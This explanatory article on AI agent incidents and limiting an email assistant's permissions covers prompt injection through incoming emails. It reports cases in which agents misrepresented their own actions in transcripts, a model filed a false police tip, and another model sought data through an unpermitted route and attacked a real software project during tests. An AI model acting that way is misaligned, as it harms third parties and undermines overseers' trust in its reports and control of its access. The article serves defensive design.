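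Even the records were not fully reliable. Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents misrepresented some of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. A monitor that reads only an agent's transcript could miss this, so it is safer to compare the transcript with a separate record, such as the network log. The investigators also had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they say these agents were often unreliable.

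OpenAI invited the investigators and could redact non-public information, but they report that, apart from what they note in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR's president told US senators in September that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Most of those facts still come from companies reviewing their own records.

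### Why a simple product can need strict limits

An email assistant uses very little of a frontier model's ability, but people other than the user may be able to direct the rest. Anyone can send the user an email, and the model receives it as text along with the user's request, so it may mistake a sentence in the email for an instruction. This is called *prompt injection*. If the assistant can also open files and send messages, a stranger's email may influence which files it opens and what messages it sends.

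An agent can also cause trouble without instructions from a stranger. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had to perform example tasks on random web pages. The model came across a page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police, whose system marked the tip as spam. In another Anthropic test, the much stronger Mythos 5 had to identify the place in a photograph and tried to get data from a government map server by a route it had no permission to use.

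Both models did harm, or tried to, with access that their tasks barely needed. Under *least privilege*, the usual remedy in computer security, a program gets only the permissions its task requires, which for the summariser are very few.

| Permission | Does a summary need it? | What could a misled assistant do with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the open email | Yes | Write a false summary |
| Search the whole mailbox | No | Reveal other messages |
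| Open and edit files | No | Reveal or damage documents |
| Send messages | No | Write to people in the user's name |
| Contact outside addresses | No | Pass information to a stranger |

The limits have to be in the software around the model. In Anthropic's three incidents, the models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but their computers were connected. This gave no protection and may have made matters worse, since it led the models to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Software that blocks outside contact and records each attempt would also alert the company when a model tries.

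Different tasks need different limits. A browser that couldn't submit forms would have prevented the false police tip, but Mythos 5 was trying to read data, so stopping it would have required limiting which addresses it could reach. Engadget reports that Anthropic has since heavily restricted what models can do with some of its web tools and has rebuilt some tests so they no longer touch live websites.

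These limits also make the assistant less useful. Without access to the calendar, it can't tell the office manager that a proposed meeting clashes with another one. The company could let her grant access for one task at a time, or have the assistant draft a reply that she must approve before it goes out. But if she has to approve 40 requests a day, she will probably start approving them without reading them, much as the overloaded code reviewers did.

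### A smaller model or fewer permissions?

The company could instead keep the permissions and use a smaller model, which could do less with them. Whether this is safer depends on how easily each model is misled. The expected daily damage is *n* × *q* × *L*, where *n* is the number of misleading emails that arrive each day, *q* is the share of them the model follows, and *L* is the damage caused by each one it follows.

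A made-up example shows how the two remedies interact. Suppose ten such emails arrive, and the strong model follows 5% of them while the small one follows 40%. With access to files and outgoing mail, the strong model does $20,000 of damage each time it follows one, and the small model does $5,000. With access only to the open email, the worst either can do is write a bad summary, which costs $50.

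| Expected damage per day | Strong model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Access to files and outgoing mail | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Access to the open email only | $25 | $200 |

Reducing permissions cuts the damage by at least 99% with either model. With broad access, the small model does a quarter as much damage as the other model each time it is misled, so it is safer only if it is less than four times as easy to mislead. With narrow access, its lack of ability is no longer an advantage, and the company should prefer whichever model strangers can mislead less often.

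There is little evidence about which model that would be. The small model in Mane's trial usually followed the planted instruction, but one trial of one model can't show that large models follow such instructions less often.

Greater ability doesn't guarantee more careful behaviour either. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project during a July test. When Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. In Anthropic's earlier incidents, by contrast, the newest model stopped once it recognised that its target was real, while the older Opus 4.7 carried on. Neither comparison tested whether a stranger's email could mislead the models, and all the models ran without the safeguards of the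 public versions.

A better test would be to send the same misleading emails to a small and a large model in the same product, with the same permissions. The mail company can remove the summariser's access to files without waiting for the result, because the summariser doesn't need that access to write summaries.
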